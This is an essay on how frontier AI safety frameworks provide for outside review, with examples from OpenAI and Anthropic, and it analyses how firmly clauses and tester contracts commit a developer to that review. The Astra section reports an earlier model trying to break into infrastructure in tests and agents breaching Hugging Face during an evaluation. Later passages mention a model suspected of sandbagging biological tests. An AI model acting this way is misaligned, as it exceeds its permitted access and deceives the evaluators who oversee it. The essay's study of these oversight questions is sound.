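# External review and third-party scrutiny in frontier AI safety frameworks

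## What are frontier AI safety frameworks, and what could an outsider check?

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published its first in September 2023, and most large Western developers now have one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, defines "severe" harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The frameworks commonly cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape human control.

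The developer writes the framework, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. It can also rewrite the framework, though California and the European Union now attach some legal duties to these documents. Outsiders take part at various points, and what they can find out depends on which parts of the process they see. OpenAI's model Astra went through the whole process in the summer of 2026.

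### From threshold to release: the case of Astra

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses two, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems with no human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. A High model mainly needs safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

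OpenAI starts testing with automated evaluations and sets in advance a score for each that signals the model may have crossed a capability threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve outside experts or evaluators.

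After early results on Astra, OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination (the model may have seen the problems in training), so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed, high-severity flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days in the process. In expert-directed assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

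The next step was the capability determination, the developer's decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under the framework, this decision reflects "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, not only the scores. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so.

The safeguards had to address both people misusing the model and the model doing harm unprompted. To counter misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. On the company's own set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers, mainly classifiers that screen traffic and closer monitoring of risky accounts, have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. OpenAI used planted targets to test for unauthorised actions. GPT-5.6 Sol, running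 without production safeguards, tried to break into surrounding infrastructure in 56% of these tests, and Astra did so in none.

The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on release, and OpenAI's leadership decides, overseen by a board committee. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard the framework does not quantify. It planned a general release but at first limited the advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It then published a system card on 3 September. Developers publish these documents with their models to describe the models' tests and safeguards.

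### Four things an outsider could check

An outsider could check at least four things in that story: the model, its safeguards, the company's written risk assessment, and the company's compliance with its own framework. Finding no problems with one gives little assurance about the others, and each requires different skills and access to check.

External evaluators test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Testing for dangerous capabilities calls for a version with the refusals largely switched off, to learn what a determined attacker could eventually extract. Government institutes, above all the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), do much of this work, as do non-profits such as METR and SecureBio and private firms such as the security company Irregular. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on outside evaluations of alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves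 as its developers intend) by AISI and by Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour in AI systems.

Outside results do not always agree with the company's, or with one another. GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor from November 2026, showed little change on OpenAI's own biological tests. But *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, reports that Sequitur Research found large improvements in its evaluation, while SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. Thezvi guesses that the model recognised the tests and held back. The company is usually the one that weighs conflicting findings like these.

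To test the safeguards, the tester needs the product as customers will get it, with its refusals, classifiers and account checks all running, and tries to get past them. AISI does this too, as do security firms and independent red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weak points). This is separate from testing what the model can do, because a model that is very dangerous in the laboratory can be tolerable in release, and a moderately capable one can be badly protected. The result also depends on who picks the attacks. OpenAI measured the 91.5% for Astra on its own test set, and an outside tester with other methods and a few weeks to work might get a quite different figure.

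The written risk assessment is the argument that connects test results to a decision. At OpenAI it consists of a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report, which go to the Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic periodically publishes a Risk Report on its models. An external reviewer reads such a document and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion, possibly without using the model. METR has done this for Anthropic, and specialists in biology or computer security could do it for their fields.

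This kind of reading becomes more valuable as the determinations get harder. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. In its log of framework changes, the company conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). More benchmarks may not fix that, but a second reader who can see the reasoning might at least catch a weak step in it.

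A compliance review asks whether the company did what its framework says. Anthropic's look back at its first year, published in October 2024, gives an idea of what turns up:

- It had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy, arguably without the policy amendment that this required.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.
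- The tests in one domain had not been built to establish the safety margin, a sixfold "scaling buffer", that the policy mentioned.

Anthropic judged that its lapses posed minimal risk in every case. That may well be right, but Anthropic was assessing itself, and testing Claude would not have revealed a missed deadline. An outsider could find one by comparing records with written procedures, as audit firms do in other industries. These firms know far less than AISI about exploits or pathogens, but they may not need to know much about them for this job.

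Astra raises harder compliance questions than a late test does. If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical.

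It is unclear whether the duty to halt began on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, or only on 1 September, and whether the safeguards in the September post amount to a Critical standard. OpenAI arguably kept to its text, since the safeguards came before the formal determination. But an outsider would need the Safety Advisory Group's records to settle the point, and the framework provides for those records as part of internal transparency.

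### What the Seoul commitments ask for

METR, then known as ARC Evals, worked out the general design of these policies in 2023. The first version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September that year, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

Days later, governments turned the practice into an expectation. At the AI summit in Seoul, which South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI of China. The signatories agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They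 also agreed that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Under the eighth and last numbered commitment, companies are to "explain how, if at all, external actors", such as governments, civil society, academics and the public, take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of the framework, and the company's adherence to it. Because of the words "if at all", companies only have to give an account, and a company that reported involving no outsiders would have met the commitment.

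Other passages go a little further. Risk assessments should consider the results of external evaluations, such as those by independent evaluators or home governments, but only "as appropriate". Trusted actors should have input into the thresholds. The signatories also affirm a list of current best practices that includes external red-teaming for severe and novel threats. This comes closest to requiring outside involvement, but the text doesn't specify who the red-teamers are, how much access they get or what happens to their findings.

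Even so, the eighth commitment lists adherence alongside risk, so the idea that outsiders might check compliance was there from the start. The adequacy of a framework is a different question, because anyone can judge much of it from the published text.

### The frameworks and their versions

In February 2025, the Paris deadline prompted the release of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework and G42's Frontier AI Safety Framework. xAI released a draft that month and a fuller Risk Management Framework in August. Naver had published its AI Safety Framework in June 2024. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI issued a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025, which is guidance for developers in general rather than a company's promise about its own models.

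| Publisher | Document | Version and date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.3, 26 May 2026 (3.4 has followed) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3, September 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 |
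| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | August 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | June 2024 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | 1.0, July 2025 |

The dates given for Google DeepMind and the entries below it are for 2024 and 2025 editions, and newer ones may have replaced some of them by late 2026. These frameworks can change quickly. Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, and revised it three times in the next three months. One revision dealt with who may call for external review of a Risk Report, and another changed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anyone checking compliance therefore has to establish when the conduct occurred and use the version in force on that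 date.

OpenAI's framework is the one whose current version is least clear. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach extending beyond the existing framework and that it "will evolve" the document, but gave no date for the change. In a press report, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) went further, calling the change a rewrite and dating most of the existing text to December 2023. That dating understates the changes made in version 2, which in April 2025 dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels, removed persuasion from the framework and made AI self-improvement a separate category.

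OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement for version 2 by mid-November 2026. When it declared Astra Critical on 1 September, it linked to the April 2025 update and used the threshold definition given there. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still sorts models into High and Critical in the same three areas. This is strong evidence that version 2 remains in force, but not proof, because a light revision that kept those categories would look much the same from outside.

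OpenAI (2026) presents its other document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as an explanation of how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU. It keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including for internal practices that go beyond the law. The governance document includes harmful manipulation among its risks, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier.

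## When does a promise of outside review give anyone a right?

Most of these frameworks mention outside experts, but whether the mention commits the developer to anything depends on the wording. Suppose one developer writes that it "may seek input from external experts" before a release, while another writes that it "will give an external evaluator four weeks with the model". Both can truthfully say that their frameworks provide for outside review, but if no outsider ever sees either model, only the second developer has broken a commitment.

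### Rights, permissions and powers

In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, Hohfeld (1913) complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things. In the strict sense, a right is a claim against someone who owes a corresponding duty. If X has a right that Y stay off X's land, then Y owes X a duty to stay off. We can therefore find out whether an outsider has a right by asking what the company has a duty to do and to whom it owes that duty.

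Hohfeld used "privilege" to mean the absence of a duty to refrain. In his example, the owners of a shrimp salad tell X to eat it if he can, but don't agree not to interfere. X wrongs nobody by eating it, but an owner who holds on to the dish doesn't violate any right of X's. An evaluator is in much the same position when a company lets it test a model without promising how much access it will get or for how long.

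A power is the ability to change legal relations by one's own act. In Hohfeld's example, an innkeeper has no duty to take in a traveller until the traveller applies properly and offers payment. A framework could give a named reviewer a similar power by letting the reviewer call for a review and obliging the company to cooperate when that happens.

Companies, for their part, can amend the framework. A voluntary framework is closer to an ordinary offer, which the person making it can revoke before the other side accepts, than to an option, which the seller can't revoke once it is sold. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 paper, points out that when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, no external body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences. An evaluator with a signed contract is better protected, because one party can't normally change a contract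 alone.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Hohfeld was writing about relations that courts enforce, and a company's published policy often creates none. Treaties raise a similar difficulty, since many of them read like law but have no court behind them. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, grade such texts on three dimensions:

- **Obligation** is the extent to which a rule legally binds the parties.
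- **Precision** is how unambiguously the rule defines what they must do.
- **Delegation** is how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

Obligation, precision and delegation are each a matter of degree, and a text can be strong on one and weak on another. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is moderately precise but explicitly not binding.

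Vague rules can work well if an independent body applies them. "Due care" and "conspiracies in restraint of trade" mean little by themselves, but American courts have built up case law on both. Abbott and colleagues observe that most international relations lack such a body, and that the parties usually interpret vague rules for themselves. A company does the same when it promises "appropriate" external input and then decides what was appropriate.

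More detail doesn't always give a reviewer more authority, though. *The Concept of International Delegation* notes that high precision may indicate low delegation. If a clause fixes every test and every pass mark, the reviewer has little left to judge.

### From "may" to "will"

The verbs in frameworks can be roughly ranked by how firmly they commit a company to outside review. "May" is the weakest, because a company was already free to consult anyone it liked. With "aim to", a company promises only an attempt, much as the International Monetary Fund's articles require members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies. An outsider can ask for signs of effort but can't complain about the result. "Will where feasible" creates a duty with an exception for when review isn't feasible, and plain "will" removes that exception, at least on paper.

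It also matters which party is the subject of the verb. "The company may consult an evaluator" adds nothing, while "the evaluator may publish its report" could be the most valuable line in the document.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scoring took verbs into account, with "we may consider" marked below "we will". xAI's scores for outside verification and information sharing fell when it replaced "would" with "may" in several places between February and August 2025.

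But even "will" binds a company only weakly if the company alone judges whether the condition attached to it is met. If a company promises that "We will commission an external review whenever we determine that a model poses substantially greater risk," it can keep the promise by never making that determination, and an outsider has no way to show that it should have. Many arms control treaties have the same weakness, since a state can withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The European Convention on Human Rights also has escape clauses, but Abbott and colleagues note that a court and a commission supervised their use.

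A promise of outside review that depends on a capability threshold may be no firmer than one that depends on "substantially greater risk", because the company also decides whether the threshold has been reached. The timing of that decision can matter a great deal, as the doubt over when OpenAI's duty to halt work on Astra began shows. There is less room for dispute when the promise is tied to a calendar date or a public release.

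The voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House had the same problem. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that none of the commitments set conditions for satisfactory conduct, and warned that they lose integrity if companies declare them fulfilled on their own judgement.

### Nine matters a clause can settle

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, pose six practical questions: who conducts the review, what information they use, how they assess compliance, what becomes public, how the findings affect development and deployment, and when reviews take place. They have in mind a company that volunteers for a review. Other questions become pressing once the company and the reviewer disagree, such as who chose the reviewer and whether anyone can enforce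 the arrangement. A clause on outside review of any kind can settle nine matters:

1. **Trigger:** what makes a review happen?
2. **Selection:** who chooses the reviewer?
3. **Independence:** which ties to the company rule a reviewer out?
4. **Access:** which models, records and staff does the reviewer get?
5. **Timing:** does the review finish before the decision it concerns?
6. **Publication:** who decides what the public sees?
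7. **Reply:** must the company answer the findings?
8. **Effect:** what does a bad finding change?
9. **Enforcement:** who can act if the company breaks the clause?

Here is an invented clause on testing before release, in a version that settles almost none of them:

> We may seek input from external experts on our most capable models, where appropriate, and will take it into account in our decisions.

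This is a consultative clause. It leads the company to seek outside views without owing the outsider access, publication, a reply or an effect on the decision. A binding version needs more words:

> Before we release a model under a new version number, an external evaluator will test it for dangerous capabilities. An independent panel will appoint the evaluator, which must hold no shares in our company and earn less than a tenth of its income from us. For 30 days the evaluator will have the final model with its refusals switched off, our test results, and interviews with the staff who ran the tests. After receiving the evaluator's report, we will wait at least 14 days before releasing the model. We may correct factual errors and ask the panel to remove hazardous details, and the evaluator will then publish the report. We will publish a written response to the report before release. If the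 evaluator finds that the model has crossed a capability threshold, we will hold the release until the safeguards for that threshold are in place. The evaluator may take any breach to binding arbitration.

The consultative version has no real trigger, because the company decides when input is appropriate. Such wording is common. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes its member firms' practices for carrying out third-party assessments "where appropriate". The binding version has a trigger anyone can see, since version numbers are public, although a company could try to pass off a large change as a minor update. The consultative version would also let an expert's comments arrive the day after release and inform some later decision, while the binding version requires the company to have the report at least two weeks before release.

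"External experts" could include a former employee or a consultant who depends on the company for most of their income. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between company and auditor. The binding clause uses the panel to address selection, and limits shares and income to address independence. It doesn't specify who appoints the panel, so a determined company might regain some influence over selection.

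A promise of outside "input" could mean comments on a slide deck. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that grant deeper access usually do so through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. If the framework spells out the access, everyone can know what the evaluator was supposed to get. The evaluator also needs the final model, because results from an early version may not hold for the one that customers use.

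Under the consultative clause, the company controls publication and could quote only the favourable half of an expert's opinion. This gap is industry-wide. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve frameworks a score of zero for committing to let outside evaluators write independently and without suppression. The binding clause gives the company a chance to correct errors, as Brundage and colleagues also recommend, but the panel decides on redactions. A company that could make redactions alone might remove embarrassing details along with hazardous ones. If the company promises only to take an expert's advice into account, it does so out of sight, and an expert whose advice was ignored may never find out. A written reply at least shows the company's reasons.

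A bad finding has no set effect in the first version, but in the second it delays the release, and the evaluator can go to arbitration if the company releases the model anyway. In Hohfeld's terms, the evaluator then has both rights and a power to act on them. Without arbitration, the rest of the clause would depend heavily on the company's goodwill and concern for its reputation. The company could still delete the clause from its framework, so a cautious evaluator would want the same terms in a contract.

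Most real clauses will fall between these two. Counting the matters a clause settles would be misleading, because a gap on one matter can undo a strength on another. For example, if the company can block the report, the public may learn nothing from a review, even if the reviewer had thirty days of excellent access.

### Does this reward drafting over conduct?

A company could settle all nine matters in writing and then delay acting on them, while one whose framework has two vague sentences might let government testers see everything. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their own scores may overrate companies with detailed commitments and poor follow-through, and underrate those that do more than they write down. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. They also suggest that companies away from the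 frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious frameworks, since they face less pressure to carry them out. A company could also keep a promise to hire an auditor but choose an incompetent one.

A strong clause therefore does not prove that a company is safe. But the text determines what an outsider can later demand. A company can quietly drop a good practice that it never wrote down, and nobody can accuse it of breaking a promise.

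A dispute from February 2026 shows how much the wording can matter. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required at the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI rejected this reading but called its own wording "ambiguous". According to modelrepublic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI said the safeguards were meant only for models that also show long-range autonomy. Modelrepublic files the episode under "evading the rules". Whoever was right, the Midas Project could make the accusation only because the framework stated a requirement rather than something OpenAI "may" do, and the loose wording of that requirement gave OpenAI a defence.

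Abbott and colleagues kept compliance out of their definition of legalization for a related reason. If a rule counted as law only when people obeyed it, nobody could ask whether making rules more law-like improves obedience. It is likewise better to judge a framework's text separately from the company's conduct, and to treat the company's record as evidence of how reliable its promises are.

### The case for consultative wording

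Methods for evaluating AI are still immature. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which brings together nine countries and the European Union, has refocused its work on strengthening the science behind evaluations. NIST, the American standards agency, proposed to keep specific methods out of a draft standard on AI testing because the methods are changing so much. Notes published by UK AISI list basic open questions, including what evaluators should prioritise, what they should share and how flexible their report templates should be. A clause that named particular tests could be out of date within months. For example, one that relied on ExploitBench would have been little help with Astra.

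Rigid clauses have other drawbacks. Reviewers may work through a checklist and miss a danger that isn't on it, and a company that expects every remark to become public may be less candid with them. Some companies might also refuse a binding clause but accept a softer one. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) argues that states, firms and activists often prefer softer arrangements, which can have significant advantages.

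These are good reasons to leave the choice of tests open, but not to leave everything else open. A company can let somebody else pick the evaluator, or answer a report in writing, without a mature science of evaluation. Abbott and colleagues describe combining a loose rule with a strong outside interpreter as a common and effective legal response to uncertainty. The binding clause above is similar in that it names no benchmark and lets the evaluator choose its methods.

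Softer wording is easiest to justify in commitments about what happens after a bad finding. Competent evaluators can disagree, as SecureBio and Sequitur Research did over GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities, and a false alarm that automatically stopped a release could be expensive. A company worried about this could instead promise to delay the release for a fixed period and publish a response to the finding. The evaluator would lose its veto but keep its access and its right to publish.

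## What do the frameworks promise about outside testing of models and safeguards?

OpenAI made its firmest promise about outside checks on its model evaluations in its first framework, in 2023, and has since replaced that promise with weaker ones. Anthropic also leaves outside testing to its own judgement, but commits to reporting the results. In practice, OpenAI lets outsiders do far more than its frameworks require, but it largely controls the terms.

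### OpenAI's wording from 2023 to 2026

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI (2023) said it would rate its models' risks on a scorecard, before and after safeguards. The ratings covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI promised that the evaluations behind the scorecard and the safeguards "will be audited by qualified, independent third-parties". The auditors would either reproduce the findings or review the methodology, to ensure that OpenAI reported its results accurately.

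The clause was fairly specific about what auditors would do, but OpenAI kept control of when they would do it. Audits would take place "at a cadence specified by the SAG" (the Safety Advisory Group) or when OpenAI's leadership or board asked for one. Leadership appointed the group's members and had the final say on audits unless the board overruled it. OpenAI could therefore have met this commitment with one audit every few years. It didn't define "independent", and the audit records would go to the board and staff, not to the public. Still, OpenAI would plainly have broken the commitment if it had never commissioned an audit, and an outsider could have pointed that out.

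OpenAI also promised to "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases". It didn't say how much access outsiders had at the time, so nobody could use this promise to show that access had shrunk.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, no longer includes an audit of model evaluations. It keeps the Preparedness Scorecard, which the auditors were supposed to check, but renames it Capabilities Reports, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI didn't mention the audit's removal in the announcement or among the twelve key changes in its changelog, although it did list a lower priority for safety drills, another accountability measure from 2023. Readers could discover the removal only by comparing the two versions, though a list of "key changes" needn't be complete.

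OpenAI replaced the audit with two conditional promises. On capabilities, it "will work with third-parties to independently evaluate models" if it deems that a deployment "warrants deeper testing", and only "when available and feasible". OpenAI decides whether each of these conditions is met.

This promise is weaker than it looks because the Safety Advisory Group considers deeper testing after it has read the results of OpenAI's automated evaluations, and it can decide against further testing if the scores are low. OpenAI is thus more likely to call in outsiders when its own tests have raised a suspicion than when they have missed something. With GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, OpenAI could have treated its own flat biological results as a reason not to involve Sequitur Research, which found large improvements.

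The promise on testing safeguards takes much the same form. OpenAI will work with outsiders if it judges that a deployment warrants outside stress testing and "if high quality third-party testing is available". It "may seek this out in particular" for models above the High threshold. OpenAI can't release such a model without strong safeguards, but it doesn't have to let outsiders stress-test them first.

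Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dropped the beta's commitment to involve outsiders, but it improved what OpenAI will do if it decides to involve them. It provides for independent evaluations, which produce new evidence, whereas an auditor who reviews methodology may never work with the model directly. It also added a separate clause on safeguards.

An appendix on security contains one exception. For models with High capability, OpenAI requires third-party auditors to validate its security controls regularly, and it commits to summarising key findings publicly from time to time. It doesn't qualify this with "if we deem". The difference is probably due to the maturity of security auditing, since companies have long hired auditors to check information security against standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2. No comparable standard exists for testing whether a model can help to build a pathogen,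 so "when available and feasible" may reflect a real shortage of evaluators, but a shortage doesn't explain why OpenAI alone should decide whether an outside test is needed.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) has the weakest wording. Under its section on external experts, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" to help assess risks or judge whether safeguards are sufficient, but is not required to. This input "may include" independent evaluators and stress tests of safeguards for models approaching or reaching a new risk tier.

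Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI lists "resource-intensive third party evaluations" among the evidence it considers when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is a little stronger because it suggests that OpenAI can't simply ignore an outside evaluation once it has one, though it doesn't require the company to get one.

OpenAI's promises weakened mainly in 2025. The wording moves from "will" to "may" across the three texts, but the last change is less clearly a retreat, because OpenAI kept version 2 alongside the governance framework and its conditional promises from 2025 still stand. A company also has an obvious reason to choose cautious verbs in a text that regulators will read. OpenAI could have restored a firmer promise in 2026 but did not, and its planned revision of the Preparedness Framework gives it another opportunity.

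### Anthropic: outside tests "as appropriate"

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires a Risk Report to document, for each model it covers, the capability and alignment evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate" and their results.

In this clause, "will" applies to the documentation and "as appropriate" to the outside tests. Anthropic decides what is appropriate and doesn't say how it will decide. It doesn't name any kind of model, level of capability or type of risk that requires an outside test. A Risk Report based entirely on internal evaluations could satisfy the clause.

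If an external party tests a model, Anthropic's framework is most naturally read as requiring the company to document the results, including unwelcome ones. OpenAI's clauses on outside evaluators do not require this. Anthropic can redact the public version of a Risk Report, so a result might appear there only in outline, but leaving out a relevant evaluation altogether would be hard to reconcile with the framework's text.

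The clause is largely unrelated to when models are released. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model, and each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. An outside evaluator's work could therefore start after a model's release and still be included in the next scheduled report. When Anthropic publicly releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate risk analysis, but the policy doesn't require outside testing for this either.

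Anthropic also says it will "usually" seek feedback on a draft report from trusted external parties, who comment on the company's reasoning but do not have to test anything.

Anthropic's wording on safeguards is firmer. The company says it will "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, which are meant to stop people with basic technical training from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include a bug bounty programme that pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks. Unlike OpenAI's promise of stress testing, this commitment doesn't depend on a decision that a particular release warrants it. But Anthropic adds that "specifics may change" as long as the measures remain equally or more robust, and Anthropic again decides whether they do.

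That reservation could soon matter. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty program combined. It planned to judge success with a report comparing the two sets of findings. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

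Better internal testing is good for safety, but Anthropic could also use it to argue for dropping the bounty, on the grounds that the automated system keeps its protections just as robust. That argument would be flawed, because a system can find more jailbreaks overall and still miss one that an outsider with an unusual idea would have found. Outsiders would also lose the policy's clearest standing invitation to attack the safeguards, and the decision would rest on a comparison that Anthropic designed and graded.

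Anthropic's "as appropriate" is close to the "where appropriate" that the Frontier Model Forum uses for its members' practices, so Anthropic's discretion is not unusual. But the exact terms of other frameworks can't be inferred from these phrases or from OpenAI's wording. This applies to the frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, G42, the chip maker NVIDIA and the Canadian developer Cohere, and to the Chinese framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI.

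### What OpenAI gives testers in practice

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) describes three ways OpenAI uses outside testers. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of its models before release since GPT-4, and its programme goes well beyond what version 2 of its Preparedness Framework requires.

One form of outside testing is open-ended, in which an outside laboratory applies its own methods. For GPT-5, outside teams examined the model's ability to work unaided for long periods, its tendency to scheme or deceive, its usefulness in planning laboratory work, and its skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI gave them early versions of the model and some of its own results. Testers in biology and cybersecurity used versions both with and without safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the running text in which it works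 through a problem. Reading it can reveal sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) that would not be apparent from the final answers.

OpenAI has also asked outsiders to review its methods instead of running their own tests. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and modify, OpenAI deliberately trained it towards harmful abilities in biology and cybersecurity to learn how dangerous a malicious actor could make it. Few outside groups have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with external assessors. Their recommendations changed the final training process, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it rejected the others.

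This is the strongest example in OpenAI's account. The assessors received a reply, and their findings had an effect while the work was still under way, neither of which OpenAI's frameworks promise. But the assessors depended on OpenAI's choice of experiment, and they checked OpenAI's evidence rather than producing their own.

OpenAI also has outside specialists test models with tasks from their own field. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of biology experts worked with a version trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. They devised complete scenarios, tried them on the model, and scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI used the scores in its release assessments and reported the exercise in the system cards.

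By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors only models that are intended for the public or ready for production. It provides deeper access when it thinks an evaluation needs it. Some outside assessors now work inside the company, but researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained that these assessors' access is also narrow.

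OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. But an assessor that hopes for another contract may still prefer not to upset OpenAI, which has no duty to hire it again.

### Who decides what the testers can publish?

To its credit, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with testers along with this account. The excerpts are examples, and other clauses may loosen or tighten their terms, but they show how much a tester can give up in exchange for access.

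Under one contract excerpt, the evaluator (the "Supplier") may use its work for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, discloses none of OpenAI's confidential information without written permission, and OpenAI reviews and approves the publication in writing. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. Those are reasonable grounds, but the excerpt doesn't limit OpenAI to them or set a deadline for its decision.

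The definition of confidential information is broad enough to cover OpenAI's non-public models, their outputs, and any work the evaluator produced using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it to the general public by the evaluator's proposed publication date, and the term includes individual "versions and snapshots". If an evaluator found a week before launch that a model was far more dangerous than OpenAI believed, it could tell OpenAI but would need written permission to warn the public.

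The evaluator may still have to keep its results confidential after launch. Testers measure dangerous capabilities on versions of the model without refusals, which OpenAI doesn't normally release. Read literally, the contract keeps those results confidential even after ordinary customers have the safer product. In another excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years except for trade secrets, but by then the findings would mostly be of historical interest.

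In one of the excerpts, the agreement's own terms are confidential. An evaluator bound by that agreement couldn't freely tell the public what access OpenAI had promised, which makes it hard for anyone else to judge whether OpenAI provided it.

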